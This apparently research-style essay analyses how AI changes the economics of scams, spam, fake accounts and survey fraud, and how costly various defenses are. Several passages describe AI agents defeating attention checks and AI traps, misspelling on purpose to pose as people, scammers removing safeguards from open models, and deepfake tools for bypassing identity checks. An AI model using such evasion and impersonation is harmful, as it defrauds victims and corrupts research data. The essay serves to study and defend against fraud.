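The tag can also include scams run entirely by people. A fake investment site may promise profits from an "AI trading robot," and a victim who mentions the robot has made a reference to AI. Cryptocurrency features in 74% of AI-related losses, compared with 54% of all losses. The higher share could mean that scammers use AI more often in cryptocurrency fraud, or that its victims more often mention AI that was only advertised.

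So actual losses from fraud involving AI could be higher or lower than $893 million. The figure also doesn't measure the losses AI caused, because it may include some that would have happened anyway, such as when a worker uses ChatGPT to polish messages to a victim who would have paid without them being polished. To estimate the extra losses, researchers would need to compare similar operations with and without AI, which they can't do from complaints.

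### Other reasons for losses to rise

Changes in reporting can look like changes in crime. People aged 60 and over filed 1% of phishing complaints in 2023 (2,856 of 298,878) and 25% in 2025 (48,064 of 191,561). Phishers are unlikely to have changed their targets that much in two years, so the more likely causes are changes in who complains or in how the FBI records ages and types of crime. Losses per phishing complaint also rose, from $63 to $1,127, and a change in how the FBI sorts complaints could explain some of that increase.

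Cryptocurrency prices affect both the number of victims and the value of what they lose. When prices rise, a stranger's story about easy profits sounds more believable, and more people own coins that a scammer can take. If victims sent the same number of coins each year while the price rose by half, losses in dollars would also rise by half. Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the 2025 losses, enough for price changes to affect the overall trend.

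Faster payments raise losses by giving banks less time to react. In August 2025, home buyers who had wired more than $449,000 to a scammer complained to the FBI, which could get the money frozen because it was still in the receiving account. With an instant payment, the scammer could have moved it within minutes. A country that adopts instant payments could therefore lose more to scams even if scammers make no more attempts than before.

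Worldwide totals are too uncertain to show whether AI has increased losses. BCG's article on AI and financial crime cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate of about $442 billion a year in losses to scams. Amerhauser and Goodwin cite an estimate for scams and fraud that is more than twice that. Some of the difference comes from definitions, but a 20 or 30% increase caused by AI would be too small to detect between estimates this far apart.

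### Misuse that companies catch

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on misuse of their AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI have described scammers using the models to translate, write and polish messages, which matches what compound workers told Gressel and colleagues.

Security companies find similar traces in the emails they block. Wescott describes scam emails whose hidden code still contained an LLM's notes to the scammer, such as a remark that it had removed some styling "as requested." Wescott also cites a password-stealing campaign, found by Microsoft in August 2025, that hid its code inside an image file. Microsoft concluded that an LLM had written the code because it had long, overly descriptive names and needless comments. Microsoft's ordinary checks had caught the campaign because the emails had suspicious features unrelated to AI.

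Cases reported by AI developers prove that scammers use AI for a given task, but not how often, because a developer sees only what happens on its own service. It can't see scammers who run open models on their own or rented computers. Scammers who worry about being caught have good reason to do that, so those in developers' reports may be less careful than average.

Investigators also have a hard time noticing ordinary requests. A request for a complete plan to defraud pensioners stands out, but a scam worker who asks for a friendly message in Portuguese looks like any other customer. Reports therefore probably contain too many strange or ambitious schemes and too little of the translation and drafting that save the most labor.

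A rise in reported cases would also be ambiguous, because it could reflect more misuse, more investigators or more customers. A developer would provide better evidence by publishing the share of its accounts linked to scams, measured the same way every year, though the figures would cover only its own models.

### A forecast of costs falling by 90%

BCG, a consulting firm, predicts a much larger effect than any seen so far. It estimates that once AI agents can handle scams and fraud from start to finish, the cost of running them could fall by 90% or more and the number that succeed could at least double. It expects that within one or two years, agents will be able to run scams for days or weeks. It expects open models to trail the best commercial ones by six to twelve months, and people remove the safeguards from new open models within days.

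BCG doesn't break the costs down, but the labor-share formula can be used to check the 90% cost reduction. Labor would have to make up at least 90% of the total cost even if AI were free, and about 91% if AI cost 1% as much as the workers it replaced.

Replacing the chat workers in the hypothetical scam compound described earlier would save less than BCG's figure, since they accounted for 38 to 64% of its costs, excluding the launderers. BCG imagines agents doing all the work, which would also eliminate the senior staff and raise the labor savings to between 71 and 84%. An operation with no staff also needs much less space. If the compound's monthly spending on rent, software and supplies fell from $100,000 to $10,000, its total costs would drop by about 96%, and BCG's figure would be correct.

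But the compound still has to pay launderers $400,000 a month, more than it spends on its chat workers at either wage. With laundering included, its total costs fall by only 45 to 59%. BCG's estimate is therefore plausible for the cost of persuading victims but too high for the cost of the whole fraud, unless AI also makes laundering cheaper.

Doubling is a modest increase compared with the 90% fall in cost that BCG expects. If fraud rose in inverse proportion to cost, it would increase tenfold. BCG's two numbers imply that each halving of costs raises successful fraud by only about 23%, so BCG must be assuming, at least implicitly, that something other than cost limits fraud. At the same rate, the smaller cut of 45 to 59% would raise successful fraud by 20 to 31%.

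*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, the journal version of Heiding and colleagues' email experiment, calculates that AI could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Profit can multiply this much when it starts near zero. If an email brings in $1 and costs 99 cents, cutting the cost to 49 cents makes the profit 51 times as large, but the number of emails worth sending might increase only slightly.

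### A range for the next few years

The ranges below are rough estimates of how much the volume of each kind of abuse would grow, based on the costs in earlier sections. The low end uses the weak response in BCG's forecast, where halving the cost per attempt increases volume by 23%. The high end assumes that halving the cost doubles the volume. Both assume that everyone committing the abuse switches to AI and that defenses don't change.

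| Kind of abuse | Cost per attempt before AI | Cost with AI | Volume compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam on a site that requires only a CAPTCHA | 0.1 cents | 0.018 cents | 1.7 to 5.6 times |
| Spam on a site that also requires an email address | 0.6 cents | 0.52 cents | 1.05 to 1.16 times |
| New fake account with a phone check | 10.6 cents | 10.5 cents | 1.00 to 1.01 times |
| Fake account kept active for a month | 74 cents | 17 cents | 1.6 to 4.4 times |
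| Three-week scam chat | $14.50 | $3.91 | 1.5 to 3.7 times |

The first row is the least certain. It leaves out the cost of internet addresses, which sites block when they see too much spam. If addresses add 0.1 cents to each attempt, the range shrinks to between 1.2 and 1.7 times. The spammer's AI must also solve the site's puzzle, and it could fail to do so for months after the site introduces a new type.

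The number of fake accounts should hardly change on sites that check phone numbers. The estimate for active accounts assumes that AI can post and scroll for a month at a tenth of the cost of a worker, and it leaves out the cost of phones. It mainly implies that more of the existing fake accounts would look as if real people used them. A site might then find as many fake accounts as it does today but take longer to recognize each one.

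AI could do the most damage in scam chats. The estimate covers attempts, so estimating the number of victims requires another assumption. If the additional targets are half as likely to pay as the original ones, successful frauds rise to between 1.2 and 2.4 times the present number. If the additional victims also send half as much money each as the original ones, total losses rise to between 1.1 and 1.7 times their present level. If launderers can't handle any more payments, neither successful frauds nor losses rise.

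BCG's doubling is near the top of this range for successful frauds. The lower half seems more likely over the next year or two, mainly because established compounds have little reason to replace their workers quickly. If AI takes over only a third of the trade, attempts would increase by about 16 to 90%, instead of 48 to 270%.

An increase of this size could be hard to detect in the loss statistics. Losses reported to the FBI doubled between 2022 and 2025, when AI was mostly helping human workers write. Even if AI raised losses by 70% over the following three years, the total could look like the same trend continuing. Surveys of how often scammers contact people, in which languages, and how much money they ask for would show the change sooner.

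## Defenses that work by costing attackers human time

Many defenses against fraud work because getting past them takes someone's time. A CAPTCHA takes a few seconds, and a buyer who insists on a phone call before paying takes several minutes. One way to judge such a defense is to ask what it requires from the attacker and whether AI supplies that more cheaply.

If a scam worker earns $2 an hour, a check that takes ten minutes adds 33 cents to each attempt, or about $3,300 to 10,000 attempts. If an AI model can pass the check for one cent, the total falls 97%, to $100. The model's price matters as much as its ability. A check that a model can pass for $5 still keeps out anyone who would earn only $1 by passing it.

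If an honest customer's time is worth $15 an hour, a ten-minute check costs them $2.50, far more than it costs the scammer. That was acceptable when scammers relied on human labor, because the customer goes through the check once and the scammer thousands of times. The check is harder to justify when AI lets the scammer complete it for a cent.

### Bad grammar and repeated text

People often treat poor spelling and awkward phrasing as signs of a scam. Scammers could always have written better messages, but only by hiring more expensive workers. An LLM writes fluently in many languages for the same price. Mistakes may still reveal a careless scammer, but a well-written message is no longer reassuring.

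Looking for signs of AI writing doesn't help much either. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which readers recognized AI-written texts only 40% of the time.

A model can also make mistakes on purpose. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that takes surveys while posing as a person with a given age, income and education. It misspelled words over three times as often when posing as someone with little schooling as when posing as a college graduate. One answer read, "I wanna help fight climate change so kids dont get sick from polution."

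Filters that look for repeated messages have a similar weakness. They used to force spammers to write many versions of a text or settle for crude templates, but an LLM can write a new version for every recipient. When Westwood's agent answered the same open question repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity of about 0.07, where 1 means identical.

LLMs don't always vary their wording this much, however. In *Send to which account?*, Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025) studied a system that used ChatGPT to write to scammers while posing as a victim. On average, 42% of the four-word sequences in its messages had not appeared in its earlier ones, compared with 54% for the scammers' messages. The system kept asking for a bank account to pay into, often in the same phrases. A filter could still catch a spammer whose messages repeated phrases this often.

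### Conversation as proof of sincerity

A long conversation used to be some evidence of sincerity, because nobody can spend hours talking to each of thousands of strangers. By the earlier estimate, a cheap model can keep up three weeks of chat for about a tenth of what a scam worker costs, and its operator can run as many chats as there are people willing to reply. Weeks of friendly messages are therefore much weaker evidence now.

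Asking a seller for a name or phone number does little good if the buyer doesn't check it. In Squire's simulated furniture sales, wary buyers paid a model that had invented a phone number. Calling the number would have exposed the lie, but only because the seller didn't control the line. The effort of answering questions would not have stopped an AI seller.

Phone calls have probably kept more of their value as a defense than text has, because the AI callers in the 2024 experiments were not clearly cheaper than human workers. Better speech models should reduce that advantage.

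Video calls worked well against human workers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how psychologist Leib Litman, co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, and his team invited respondents whose survey answers looked automated to video interviews. They found people, typically from other countries and with little English. In an earlier test, the team showed suspicious respondents pictures of objects such as an eggplant, and 96% gave the Indian English names, such as "brinjal."

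An AI agent posing as an American would have no reason to write "brinjal" instead of "eggplant." A live video interview is harder to fake, but it takes as much of the interviewer's time as the respondent's. For an interviewer paid $15 an hour, a ten-minute interview costs $2.50, more than most short surveys pay. A company can afford that only for the few respondents it already suspects.

### Attention checks in paid surveys

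People commit minor fraud in paid surveys by lying to qualify, rushing through the questions or using several accounts. Survey companies try to catch them with attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads carefully will answer correctly. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that these checks were meant to catch careless people, and that LLMs follow complicated instructions reliably.

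Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, gave his agent 20 attention checks 300 times each, and it made ten mistakes in 6,000 tries. It also avoided traps designed for AI. It declined 97.7% of the time when asked to do things that few people can, such as quote the Constitution exactly. It typed 17 every time when told to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was an LLM.

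The agent cost about 5 cents per survey, which Westwood compares with a standard payment of $1.50. That leaves a profit of $1.45, but a fraudster could already make almost as much by hiring a person. If a survey takes eight minutes, a worker paid $2 an hour costs 27 cents, which leaves $1.23. Attention checks take up only a small part of those eight minutes, so they never added much to the cost of hiring a careful worker. AI's main advantage is volume. A worker can finish seven or eight surveys an hour, while software could take hundreds at once if its operator had enough accounts and invitations.

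Much of the criticism of Westwood's paper concerned those accounts. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey from a link is much easier than joining a survey company's panel, building up a believable history and staying undetected. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.

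Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) makes a similar case for the company's own panel. Members need a US mobile number from a paid carrier, and Verasight compares their details with public records such as the voter file. It also limits how many surveys each member can take, and says this leaves "no upside" to using a sophisticated agent. None of these measures depends on how much effort a survey takes.

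Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study funded by Prolific, a survey company with an interest in this dispute. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a person, but around 16% of those from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than LLMs, since LLMs did better than people on the same survey. But the study used respondents with high approval ratings, and Westwood objected that outsiders could not test Prolific's detection tool.

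The best evidence so far comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026). They tried 12 tests for AI on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several AI agents, then kept the five that best separated the two groups. These measured typing patterns, set tasks that are easy for AI but hard for people, hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and used an automatic check from Google. They then ran the survey on seven platforms.

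| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate was not clearly different from the in-person rate, while MTurk's was far higher. A failure doesn't always mean that an AI agent took the survey, because a person who pastes in an answer from ChatGPT can also fail the typing test. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a small trial on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. As in the scam compounds, people using AI may be more common than AI working alone.

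The tests caught every agent that outside experts built without knowing what the tests were. A designer who knew the tests and could practice on them built an agent that was never caught. But it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1, about 125 times the cost of Westwood's agent. Good tests can therefore make AI more expensive than the person it replaces, at least while the details of the tests stay secret.

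Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and too expensive to make money. Slowness matters little to someone who can run many copies at once. Cost matters more, but the agent would break even if its cost fell by 84%, and the models in Squire's experiment differed in price by much more than that.

A high cost also deters only attackers who are trying to make money. Most probably are, since Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, describe the people using agents as participants "trying to earn a few dollars." But Westwood calculates that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls just before the 2024 US election. Even at $6.23 each, 52 would cost $324, which a political campaign or foreign government could easily afford if it could get them onto the panel.

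### Human review of reports and appeals

Some defenses take more of the defender's time than the attacker's. When a platform lets users report abuse or appeal an account closure, someone has to read what they write. Writing a false report used to take about as long as reading one, which limited how many a platform received. AI makes a plausible report quicker to write but no quicker for a person to check.

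*Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot-care survey from September 2025 that shows how quickly reviewers can fall behind. The survey was expected to get about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of the responses. If each response took two minutes to check, checking them all would take 78 hours and cost about $1,170 at $15 an hour. Producing the extra 2,302 responses at 5 cents each would have cost $115.

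The same thing could happen to appeals. Suppose a platform gets 1,000 honest appeals a week and has enough staff to review 1,200. If scammers spend $250 to add 5,000 false ones at 5 cents each, the staff need five weeks to get through one week's appeals. Honest customers then wait longer, or the staff give each case a fifth of the usual time.

Automating part of a review lowers its cost, but the human part soon makes up most of what remains. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* tested this in another field, where companies that make DNA to order have to check who their customers are. A person working without AI took 15.6 minutes per customer, which cost $14.04. When AI gathered the information and a person reviewed its report, the cost fell to between $1.14 and $1.74. About $1.08 of that was for the human review and would remain even if the AI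 were free.

If appeals cost the same to check, AI assistance would cut the platform's cost from about 280 times the attacker's 5 cents to between 23 and 35 times. Dropping the human review would narrow the gap much more, but a scammer could then keep rewording an appeal until the software accepted it. No person would catch the software's mistakes about honest customers, either. A platform can also limit each account to one appeal, so that every false appeal uses up an account. AI does little to make accounts cheaper on sites that check phone numbers.

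### Scambaiting

Scambaiters pretend to be victims to waste scammers' time or learn how a scam works. In Herley's terms, they are false leads. In the earlier example, the implausible email made the scammer a profit of $8,000 when each reply cost $20 to follow up. If scambaiters send another 400 replies, following them up costs $8,000 and wipes out the profit. If AI follows up for 20 cents a reply, the 400 extra replies cost the scammer only $80.

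Baiting a scammer by hand takes as much of the baiter's time as the scammer's, so defenders began automating it years before scammers had LLMs. According to Siadati and colleagues, a system called Re:Scam answered scam emails from fixed templates, and one called Lenny played recorded clips to phone scammers. Both systems were repetitive, but they used up scammers' working hours and cost almost nothing to run.

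Siadati and colleagues analyzed the first large field trial of an LLM in this role. Over five months in production, the system wrote to 2,638 email addresses that scammers had used. It got replies from 1,285, and 466 conversations (17.7% of all attempts) produced details of a mule account. The paper reports a success rate of about 32% among scammers who replied, but 466 out of 1,285 is 36%, and some of its other counts are also inconsistent. Half of the successes came within 3.3 days.

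A person checked every message before the system sent it. For the first 120 days the reviewers sent the LLM's text unchanged, and for the last 34 they could edit it. The success rate was nearly the same in both periods, at 17.8% and 17.3%. When reviewers could edit, scammers revealed their account details sooner, after an average of 3.8 days instead of 8.9, but part of that difference may be because the shorter period left less time for slow conversations to succeed.

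The trial wasted little of the scammers' time. They sent 9,320 messages, which would have taken 311 hours at two minutes each. That time is worth about $520 for a worker who earns $500 a month for 300 hours. If the reviewers spent 30 seconds on each of the system's 9,477 messages, their time cost almost $1,200 at $15 an hour. The account details were worth far more than the scammers' lost time. If banks had used them to stop one $1,000 payment to every tenth account, they would have saved victims about $46,000.

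In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) got similar information from people selling illicit video chats on Telegram, a trade that scammers also use for blackmail. Their LLM posed as a customer and contacted 53 sellers. Of the 38 who replied, 30 revealed a way to pay, often in an image. Sellers want customers to know how to pay, so this was an easier test than a romance scam. Here too, people checked every message, which limited how many sellers the researchers could contact.

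If scammers also use AI, wasting their time depends on how much each side can spend. Suppose 2% of real targets pay $1,000 after a three-week chat. With human workers, at $14.50 per chat, a scam with 100 real targets becomes unprofitable once it also chats with 38 decoys. With AI, at $3.91 per chat, it takes 412 decoys. Defenders with the same costs as the scammer would have to spend a dollar for every dollar they made the scammer waste.

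The scammer could also ask every target for a small payment early on. Real victims might pay, but decoys would also have to pay to keep the conversation going. Even then, the scammer has to tell the decoy where to send the money. Automated scammers may reveal their accounts to more decoys than human workers did, because they can answer everyone. The account details are therefore the useful part of scambaiting, and their value depends on how quickly banks act on them.

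### Charging computation instead of labor

Proof-of-work avoids the problem of cheap labor by making the sender's computer do the work. The idea comes from Dwork and Naor (1993), who proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* that a computer should have to solve a puzzle before sending an email. Solving it might take ten seconds, while the recipient's computer could check the answer in a hundredth of a second.

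One of their puzzles uses square roots. The sender's computer turns the message, recipient and time into a number *x*, then looks for a number *y* whose square leaves the same remainder as *x* when divided by a very large prime. For a prime of the size they suggest, finding *y* takes roughly 1,000 multiplications, but checking it takes only one. Because *x* depends on the recipient and the time, a spammer can't reuse the answer. People could exempt friends and mailing lists, and other bulk senders could pay a fee to skip the puzzle.

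Replacing workers with AI doesn't make a proof-of-work calculation cheaper. But the calculation has to be expensive enough to stop spammers and cheap enough for everyone else. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated whether any level of difficulty would do both.

One estimate of how long a computer should have to work on a puzzle before sending each email assumes that the spammer buys computers. Each costs about $1 a day to run, and the spammer wants to earn another $1 from it. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email, so a computer would need to send 2,000 a day to bring in $2. To keep it from sending that many, each puzzle must take 43 seconds. A second estimate assumes that spammers control a million hijacked computers, which cost them nothing. To keep spam to 1% of legitimate email, each computer would have to be limited to 250 emails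 a day, or one every 346 seconds.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, well below both limits. But some people send far more, often within an hour or two, and many have slower computers than a spammer would buy. Using records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton estimated that the puzzles would disrupt 5% of legitimate users under the first limit and 13% under the second. They concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email would not work.

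Adam Back, who had invented a well-known proof-of-work system for email, objected that the calculation ignored the option of requiring proof-of-work only for a first message to a stranger. In an email reply, *Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) accepted that this might change the figures but said it would add many complications, and concluded that proof-of-work "cannot be a complete solution in itself."

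Proof-of-work has recently returned as a defense against scrapers, programs that copy large numbers of web pages, often to train AI models. Xe Iaso released Anubis in January 2025 after Amazon's scraper overloaded Iaso's server. Anubis is a free tool that makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before the site loads. Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* quotes the argument that the computing required is marginal for one person but prohibitive for a company that scrapes millions of sites.

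That probably overstates the effect of cost. At one second per puzzle, a million puzzles take 278 hours of computing, or $278 at $1 an hour. Iaso's *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* gives a different reason for the tool's success: the most common scrapers can't run the JavaScript needed to solve the puzzle. Scraper developers can fix that, and Wikipedia's *Anubis (software)* cites an August 2025 report by Codeberg, an open-source hosting site, that many scrapers had adapted. The article also notes that the puzzles can be very slow on older devices.

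A charge this small matters to fraudsters only when each attempt earns very little. *NGCaptcha* (2025) describes a CAPTCHA that shows its pictures only after the visitor's browser has spent one or two seconds on a puzzle. At $1 an hour, two seconds cost 0.056 cents, which is negligible to a scammer who hopes to take $1,000 from a victim. But a spammer who earns $0.00001 per message would have to send 56 messages to cover it. In the earlier example, AI cut the number of messages needed to pay for a CAPTCHA answer from 100 to 18, and the puzzle would raise it to 74. Spammers with hijacked computers could still avoid the charge, just as they could in 2004.

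## Defenses that rest on identity, payments and access to models

AI makes scam conversations cheap, but it doesn't supply a passport, a real phone or a bank account. We can compare defenses that rely on these by how much they add to the cost of each successful fraud.

In the scambaiting example, each three-week chat run by AI costs $3.91 and 2% of targets pay $1,000, so the scammer spends about $196 on 50 chats for every target who pays. With human workers, at $14.50 per chat, the same 50 chats cost $725. Defenses would have to add about $530 per paying target to restore the old cost.

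A defense costs the scammer more if it applies early in the fraud. Suppose one in 50 people who chat with a scammer sends money, and a site closes each fake account after ten chats. The scammer then uses five accounts per payer, so raising the price of an account by $10 adds $50 per payer. Raising the cost of receiving a payment by $10 adds only $10 per payer, because the other 49 people send nothing.

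### Identity documents and face checks

Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and some other sites ask new customers to photograph an identity document and then their own face. Many add a liveness check, which is meant to confirm that the camera is filming a live person and not a picture.

SC Media reports on a study of 25 underground markets by the research group AMLTRIX. Sellers offered packages of identity scans and matching selfies for as little as $30, while cryptocurrency accounts that had already passed identity checks cost $200 to $400. If a $30 package reliably opened an account, competition should push the price of an account down toward $30. If the packages were the only expense, a price of $300 would fit a failure rate of nine in ten. Sellers have other expenses and want a profit, so the real failure rate is probably lower, but the checks still seem to make an account much more expensive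 than the documents.

AI mainly threatens the face check. According to Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks*, MIT Technology Review examined 22 Telegram channels and groups offering stolen biometric data, as well as software that shows the checking app a deepfake instead of the camera's picture. The sellers named well-known banks and exchanges they said they could get past, but their claims are weak evidence that the tools work.

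A demonstration by Eric Huber of TD Bank is more persuasive. American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026) reports his estimate that everything needed to defeat a bank's identity check, including a stolen Social Security number, a special printer and an AI face generator, costs less than $300. The printer is a one-time purchase, so further attempts cost much less. The security company SOCRadar puts the price of a Social Security number at $1 to $6.

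If face checks had stopped working, verified accounts should have become much cheaper. Protos' *Verified Kraken and Binance accounts going cheap on the dark web* reports an older price list, with verified accounts at $85 to $1,170 on four larger exchanges and $20 on a smaller one. SOCRadar's 2026 range for exchange accounts is about $100 to more than $1,000. These figures show no collapse in prices, although a moderate fall might not be visible because they are asking prices for different mixes of accounts.

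If a verified account, like the mules Herley describes, can be used for only one or two stolen payments, buying accounts at $200 to $400 each adds $100 to $400 per payer. Requiring a $30 identity for each chat account would add $150. If AI reduced the cost of a passable identity to $5, that requirement would add only $25.

Some checks are already that weak. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) surveyed shops that sell accounts and found one selling TikTok accounts for about $3.20, some advertised as having passed China's real-name check. Its prices also call for caution, because one shop asked $9 for a new X account, several hundred times what Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found elsewhere.

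Honest customers can usually pass an identity check in a few minutes if they have the documents, but about 850 million people have no official identification. Criminals can also steal the scans of identity documents that some sites store.

### Device attestation

A phone's maker can vouch that a request comes from a genuine device. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes how Apple devices use this to skip CAPTCHAs. An issuer verifies that the device is genuine and gives it a token, which the site accepts in place of a solved puzzle. The site receives no information about the device's owner. Most honest users lose no time, but people whose devices can't produce a token still face the CAPTCHA.

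Attestation can stop software that pretends to be a phone, but a phone farm uses real phones. In HUMAN Security's budget, 20 phones cost $1,000, or $50 each. If a site could limit each phone to five accounts, the phone would add $10 per account and $50 per payer, or less if the scammer also used it on other sites. AI doesn't make phones cheaper, but it can operate a genuine one, and the attestation looks the same whether a person or a program is using it.

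### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that neither the issuer nor the sites that accept it be able to trace what the person does with it.

To get a credential, a person shows the issuer evidence that AI can't produce by itself, such as a passport or an appearance in person. When the person later joins a site, their device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they hold a valid credential not yet used on that site and reveals nothing else. The site identifies the person by a pseudonym that works only there, so their accounts on different sites can't be linked. If a site bans someone, that person can't use the same credential to open another account there.

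Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, so that no single institution controls who can take part online. A site that accepts four issuers and allows one account per credential would have at most four accounts per person. A scammer's supply of fake accounts would then depend on how many people they could recruit, and AI does little to increase that number.

Existing systems fall short of this design. World, by its own count, has verified about 18 million people by scanning their irises. The European Union requires every member state to offer residents a digital wallet that holds a state-issued identity, and Porcelli proposes building a personhood check on top of it. The wallet would present the identity to an issuer, which would sign a limited number of tokens without seeing them. The person's browser would then use one token per visit to a participating site. If a site accepted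 tokens from two issuers and each signed five per person per period, one person could appear as at most ten visitors in that period.

This limit doesn't yet hold in practice. The issuer would count tokens by pseudonym, but the current wallet design lets people delete a pseudonym and create another, so a scammer could collect a new set of tokens by showing the same identity again. The wallet's designers have kept a limit on pseudonyms as a requirement, but the design doesn't support one yet.

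Even a perfect limit would leave objections about privacy and power. In Porcelli's system, a government that ran the issuer would know who had collected tokens, though not where they spent them. It could also revoke someone's identity to stop them from getting more tokens. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and that people may speak less freely merely because they fear being traced. A site can make the credential optional, but others may then distrust users who don't have one.

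Holders can also rent out their credentials. Idena, a blockchain project, had participants take a short test at the same moment, so that one person could not easily pass as several. Participants earned $2 to $14 for about half an hour of work every one to three weeks. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that the tests kept bots out between 2019 and 2022, but that organizers gained control of many verified people's accounts, in the best cases by paying them. Twenty-three entities controlled at least roughly 40% of the accounts by May 2022.

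Idena had tried to prevent people from selling accounts by locking up a fifth of each account's earnings. A seller could withdraw that money after a sale, and the withdrawal canceled the account. Organizers got around this by paying people to keep taking the tests. One of the paper's authors founded Idena with others and another holds its currency, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

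Renting credentials at $14 per account would add $70 per payer. Porcelli also cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25. At that price, credentials would add $125 per payer. Phone codes, at 10 to 26 cents each, add at most $1.30. People who need their credential for their own accounts might charge more than Idena's participants did, since a ban would affect them too.

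A scam compound could force its workers to enroll without paying them, but 300 workers would give it only 300 credentials per issuer. If a site accepted one issuer and banned each worker after ten chats, the compound could hold 3,000 chats there and find about 60 victims who pay. It would then need new people to enroll, even if AI handled every chat.

Sites can make renting harder by checking repeatedly that the credential's holder is present. *BioBind* (2026) describes two versions of this check for World. One compares faces on the user's phone, and the other, still a draft, compares them on a protected cloud server that sees the raw biometric data. More frequent checks would force holders who rent out their credentials to stay involved, but honest holders would also have to show their faces more often, and deepfakes might get past the check. Even without deepfakes, a holder can pass the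 check and then let an AI chat.

### Cutting off the payment

Spam shops depended on a few banks, and brand owners took advantage of this. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed sellers of counterfeit drugs and software for two years while brand owners made test purchases, identified the banks involved and complained to the card networks. Banks closed the sellers' accounts, and the sellers had trouble finding replacements. Some began screening orders to keep out test buyers, which risked losing real customers.

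Most investment and romance scams don't use a shop that can be shut down. Instead, the victim is tricked into sending a bank transfer to a mule, which British regulators call authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of domestic APP fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so a bank now loses money when it gives a mule an account.

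The refund costs the scammer nothing, so it works as a defense only if it gives banks a reason to stop more payments. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), compared the first year of the rule with April to December 2023.

| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
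| Amount stolen per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

Adjusted for the usual summer peak, the amount stolen was 21% lower, or £73 million a year. Firms reported that they had improved their monitoring, looked harder for mule accounts, delayed suspicious payments and trained staff to talk victims out of paying. Many said the rule was an important reason. Siadati and colleagues describe another source of help for banks, the account details that their scambaiting system collected and its operator passed on.

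The five firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52 to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that the rule worked, because the firms with the most to lose improved the most. But part of the pattern could be chance, since firms tend to do better after an unusually bad year.

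The rule applied to every firm at once, which left no comparison group. Losses were also falling before it took effect. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that they fell 18% between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024. Banks knew the rule was coming and may have been preparing for it, but other causes are possible. Checks that compare the name a payer types with the name on the receiving account probably explain little of the drop, because they covered about 90% of transactions before the period began.

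The 21% figure is also weak evidence about romance-baiting, because Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, and one estimate puts the average delay for investment scams at 18 months.

Some fraud seems to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from APP fraud payments sent abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and APP fraud payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. The main estimate already includes many of the cryptocurrency losses, but not the losses from payments sent abroad.

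Whether the rule was worth its cost depends partly on how much of the rise in foreign losses it caused. Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, less than the £73 million fall in fraud. But if the rule had caused the whole £39 million rise in foreign losses, the net fall would be £34 million, less than firms spent. The benefit is larger if fraud would otherwise have grown, as Frontier Economics thinks likely.

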